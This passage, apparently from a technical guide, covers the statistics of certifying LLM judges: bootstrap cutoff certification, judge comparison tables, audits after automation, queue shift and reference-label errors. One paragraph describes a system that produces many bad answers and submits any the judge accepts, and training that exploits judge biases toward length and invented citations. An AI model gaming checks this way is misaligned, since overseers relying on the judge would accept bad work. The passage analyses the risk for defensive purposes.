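2. Draw as many tasks as the calibration set contains, with replacement, and keep all the attempts at each drawn task.
3. Calculate the error rate among automated attempts at every cutoff, and repeat the draw many times.
4. Certify a cutoff if its error rate stays within the budget in at least 99.875% of the draws, and use the certified cutoff that automates the most.

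The 99.875% level comes from dividing the 5% risk by 40. With the 800 draws used in the simulations, it allows roughly one draw above the budget.

This procedure has no finite-sample guarantee. Its error rates approach the intended level as the number of tasks grows, but 20 or 84 tasks may not be enough. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of model leaderboards, treats its use of a similar method on only 12 code repositories as a stress test. Resampling repositories instead of single tasks reduced the number of models in the leading group from 13 to 4.

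Gan and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 20 to 500 tasks, about eight attempts per task and outcome correlations of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. They ran 300 trials for each combination and measured the true error rate on 150,000 new attempts. With TaskBoot, the true error rate exceeded the 10% budget in at most 1% of trials.

The ordinary method also had no recorded violations in any combination. Gan and colleagues then built three harder cases, including one that matched the corpus where the ordinary method had failed its audit, and the violation rate was at most 0.3%. They conclude that their evidence against the ordinary method comes from the audit on real data, not the simulations.

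The Bonferroni correction is probably the reason, as the preprint suggests. With 40 overlapping cutoffs, it leaves a large safety margin, which can offset some of the extra variance. A team that tests cutoffs in a fixed order, at the full 5% each, has no such margin. By the normal approximation, a judge just below the target would pass a single 5% test 12% of the time if the design effect for its errors were 2, and 23% if it were 5. The simulations are therefore reassuring about one cautious procedure, but they don't justify ignoring groups in general.

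TaskBoot also has a weakness that the ordinary method lacks. If the calibration set contains no errors above a cutoff, every draw has an error rate of zero, however few tasks there are. The Wald bound fails in the same way. On the smallest corpus, TaskBoot certified the rejection of 13 attempts from seven tasks, whereas an exact bound with the same correction would need at least 64 error-free attempts. Gan and colleagues set that result aside because they consider their method untested below 20 tasks.

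On the live web tasks, the method certified 58.5% for one judge, while the ordinary method certified 43.0%. Allowing for related items should normally make a test stricter, so the larger share suggests that the bootstrap is less cautious than an exact bound when there are few errors. In the simulations with 20 tasks, the method also automated three to nine percentage points more than the ordinary method. The preprint's statement that the two shares agree to within a point is true only with 50 or more tasks.

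The better evidence for TaskBoot comes from testing its cutoffs on tasks that weren't used to choose them. With a 10% error budget, the error rate on these test tasks was between 2.7% and 3.7% for the live web and about 1% for tool use. Every such check stayed within the budget, but by margins so wide that a less careful method might have passed too.

The study describes the alternatives as useless in practice because an exact bound with a design-effect correction certified nothing at a 10% budget. That result is partly due to the search over 40 cutoffs. On tool use, the trained judge's automated attempts had an effective sample size of about 76 and an error rate of 1.2%, or about one error. An exact test at a single cutoff fixed in advance allows three errors in 76. A team with a short, ordered list of cutoffs could therefore have kept the simple correction and still automated part of the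 queue.

### Results by judge

Gan and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter judge first on labelled attempts and then with reinforcement learning. It is small enough to run on one local machine. The table gives the share of attempts that each judge could reject without review at a 10% budget, and its AUROC, the ranking measure described in "From a bound to an automated share".

| Judge | Live web: share | Live web: AUROC | Tool use: share | Tool use: AUROC |
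|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, 4 billion parameters | 58.5% | 0.922 | 29.7% | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 0.929 | 0% | 0.794 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 0.905 | 0% | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.753 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.753 | not reported | not reported |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best on web tasks, at about 100 times the cost per decision, but certified nothing on tool use. A high share on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. The result also depends on how a team obtains the score. Claude Sonnet 5 certified nothing on the web tasks when its score was the share of ten repeated votes instead of a stated probability.

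The comparison favours the small judge, which had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 also returned a usable score on only 741 of the 1,280 tool-use attempts. Most of the gain on tool use came from the first stage of training, which raised the share from 0 to 29.3%. Reinforcement learning added 0.4 points on tool use and 2.5 points on the web, about five attempts in each case. All the figures come from a single training run.

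At a 10% budget, no judge had any certified approvals on any corpus. At 20%, there were certified approvals only on tool use, with a share of 27% for one version of the trained judge. At six minutes per review, the certified rejections would save about 30 hours of work per thousand attempts on tool use and 59 on the web. These savings come from attempts that failed, so a team that wants to release good outputs without review would save almost no time.

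### Predicting the automated share

Gan and colleagues found that two numbers available before training predict how much a team can reject automatically. They are the agents' success rate π and the untrained judge's AUROC, A:

predicted share = 1.08 × (1 − π) × (2A − 1) − 0.05

The first factor is the share of attempts that failed. The second rescales the AUROC so that a score no better than chance gives 0 and a perfect one gives 1. For the live web tasks, π is 0.26 and A is 0.897, so the formula predicts 58.5%, which is the share the trained judge reached.

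To test the formula, the study left out each corpus in turn and predicted its share from the other six. The predictions explained 96% of the variation, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points. AUROC alone explained only 47%, so success rate mattered too. But seven points are very few for fitting a line, and two of them came from corpora with fewer than 20 tasks. A third, code repair, had a share of zero because the hidden tests that decided the outcome were not in the judge's input.

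The formula also can't be right in every case. If 95% of attempts failed and the score were useless, the formula would predict that nothing could be automated, yet rejecting every attempt would be wrong only 5% of the time. A team can use the formula to decide whether to try training a judge, but it still needs a bound calculated from its own labels before it automates anything.

### When the queue changes

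A bound applies to the queue that supplied the calibration set. Lee and colleagues note that teams collect human labels in advance and keep them, while new batches arrive with different proportions of correct responses. Such a change alters how often an acceptance is right even if the judge behaves as before, as the table of base rates in "Rare classes and unequal errors" showed.

A judge may also separate right from wrong answers better for one model than for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this separation as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals the discrimination gap of Choi and colleagues. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large showed a similar difference as a judge, so Gemma 4 judging its own model family can't be the whole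 explanation. On mathematics questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Fiedler also reports a comparison of average scores in which using one model's labels to correct both models' scores produced an estimate that favoured the weaker model with high confidence. Checking whether one model's labels carry over to the other requires some labels from each, which reduces the expected saving. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem in safety testing, where judges that people had validated on one model's outputs did worse on outputs from other models.

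Jung and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they divided their chatbot comparisons so that no model appeared in both the calibration and the test data. They repeated their main experiment 1,000 times with this split. The method met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, the same rate as in the main experiment, although the average automated share fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. It met a 90% target in 90.7% of runs and automated 31.8% of the items.

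Their test is milder than a real change of models. They assigned the models to the two groups at random, so neither group was systematically newer or better, and all the replies came from the same collection of conversations. A team that calibrates on last year's models and then judges this year's faces a systematic difference between the groups. Still, the experiment suggests that a cutoff can remain valid when the only change is a new model.

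A team needs a new bound whenever it revises the judge. A new model version or an edited prompt can shift all the scores, so a cutoff of 0.9 selects different items. If the queue hasn't changed, the team can usually reuse its human labels by running the new judge on the same items. But if it edited the prompt until the judge agreed with those labels, it can no longer use them to certify the result, for the same reason that it can't choose and test a cutoff on the same data without a correction.

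Gan and colleagues had a related problem when they retrained their judge on its own certified rejections. The certified share on web tasks rose from 57.5% to 58.5% after one round, but fell to 46.5% after a second. Only 2.4% of the second round's labels were wrong, well within the 10% budget. Every new training example was a rejection, and the bound limited wrong labels but not how one-sided the selection was.

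The greatest danger comes from outputs optimised to pass the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad outputs, and a system that can't solve a task generates 50 different bad answers and submits any that the judge accepts. If the judge's errors on these answers are independent, it accepts at least one 39% of the time. A calibration set drawn before the optimisation contains no such outputs, so its bound doesn't account for them. Judges also have known biases that training can exploit. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists a bias towards longer answers regardless of quality and towards answers with citations, even invented ones.

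### Auditing items after automation

A team can notice these changes by continuing to label a random sample of the automated items. The items that people already review can't replace this sample, because they have the lowest judge scores and a team can learn little from them about accuracy above the cutoff. The reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, and nobody should be able to predict which items the team will check.

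Suppose the team automates 6,000 items a month and audits 100 of them. There are three possible results for a 90% target:

- With 5 errors or fewer, the sample passes the Wilson rule by itself.
- With 16 errors or more, the team can conclude that accuracy has fallen below 90%, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.
- With 6 to 15 errors, the audit is inconclusive.

An audit of this size detects only large changes. The chance of at least 16 errors is 87% if accuracy falls to 80%, but 43% if it falls to 85%. The team should decide in advance what to do after an inconclusive audit. Letting the judge continue without human review until there is proof of failure saves reviews, but requiring fresh proof of success before it continues protects the accuracy target.

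Repeated audits increase the risk of a false alarm. The betting test from "How the size of the calibration set changes the answer" avoids this if the team bets that accuracy is below 90%. The team starts with one unit of money, multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 after each right verdict and by 0.15/0.10 after each wrong one, and stops automating when it reaches 20 units. This takes about 245 audited items on average if accuracy has fallen to 85%, and about 85 if it has fallen to 80%.

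A long period of good verdicts uses up most of the betting money, which delays the alarm if the verdicts later get worse. The team can start a new bet each month, but each bet carries its own risk of a false alarm. Audits find errors only after the verdicts have taken effect, so they suit decisions that the team can reverse. After an announced change, such as a new model in the queue, the team should recalibrate before automating again instead of waiting for an audit to fail.

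### Errors in the reference labels

People make mistakes too. Suppose verdicts and labels have two possible values, the judge's accuracy is a, and the reference labels are wrong at a rate e, independently of the judge. The judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement r is

r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Solving for the accuracy gives

a = (r − e) / (1 − 2e)

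With 92% agreement and 5% label errors, the judge's accuracy is 0.87/0.90, or about 96.7%. Most of the label errors fall on items that the judge got right, so they count against it. Even a perfect judge would agree with these labels only 95% of the time, so agreement with them can't directly show that a judge meets a 99% target, however many labels there are.

The same correction raises the running example's lower bound from 0.883 to about 0.925, enough to automate the whole queue. But the result depends heavily on the label error rate e, which the team rarely knows. If e is 2%, the corrected bound is just under 0.90, so the gate still fails.

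Choi and colleagues extend the correction to annotators who make the two kinds of error at different rates. They point out that a team has to estimate these rates from a separate set of carefully checked items, and that labelling more ordinary items can't remove the uncertainty in that estimate.

Label errors do more damage when one class is rare. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* works through an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The reference labels are right 90% of the time in each class, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. The reference marks 180 cases as positive, half of them wrongly. The classifier marks 90 of those 180 as positive, so its recall appears to be 50% instead of 80%.

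Medical researchers have formulas for correcting this. Those in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) recover the true count of 100 from the 180 apparent positives and the known 90% rates.

### Errors that the judge and the annotators share

The correction assumes that the judge is no more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong. If both make the same mistakes, agreement overstates accuracy. Let b be the share of items on which the judge and the label are both wrong. Then

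a = r + e − 2b

With 92% agreement and 5% label errors, the judge's accuracy is 97% if it shares none of the errors and 87% if it shares all of them. In the second case, the bound of 0.883 would be above the true accuracy, and more labels of the same kind would make the team more confident in the wrong figure. Agreement equals accuracy when the judge shares half of the label errors.

Human annotators and automated judges could plausibly make the same errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that human annotators overlook misinformation and have authority bias, which is also a known bias of automated judges. A fluent answer with a false citation could deceive both.

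The effect can be large. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a new test detects 80% of cases and the reference test detects only half. If the two tend to detect the same cases, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. Similarly, if annotators and the judge both miss the subtle violations, a team could certify 90% recall for a judge whose recall is 80%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared standard correction methods and found that all of them did poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were related.

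Labels are often checked by re-examining only the items on which they disagree with the judge, which makes shared errors harder to find. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented software packages and functions in generated code, the researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined and resolved every disagreement with the judge. The final agreement was 94%. This procedure can correct a label that wrongly counted against the judge, but it misses every item on which both were wrong.

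In the running example, suppose the team re-examines the 16 disagreements and finds that 4 were annotator mistakes. That leaves 12 errors, within the Wilson limit of 13, so the team would automate the whole queue. But if the judge and the annotators were both wrong on 4 of the 184 agreements, the judge still made 16 errors. A fair check would also re-examine a random sample of the agreements, without telling the reviewers which items were agreements and which were disagreements.

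Taking the majority label from several annotators reduces independent errors. If three people each make independent mistakes on 5% of items, their majority is wrong on about 0.7%. Voting doesn't help if all three misread the guidelines in the same way or lack the expertise to spot the problem.

On some items, people disagree because the question has no clear answer. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models abandon a position under pressure from a user. Two people labelled 30 responses, and their agreement with each other was 0.395 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the judge was between 0.405 and 0.469. The study attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases. Thirty items are too few to say much about whether the two people agreed more with the judge than with each other.

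For such items, a team can promise agreement with the reviewers who would otherwise do the work, rather than with a hidden truth. Jung and colleagues set their targets this way. The bound then already accounts for random differences between reviewers, so the team shouldn't correct for them. But the bound applies only to reviewers and guidelines like those that produced the labels, so a team that labels with crowd workers can't use it to promise agreement with specialists.
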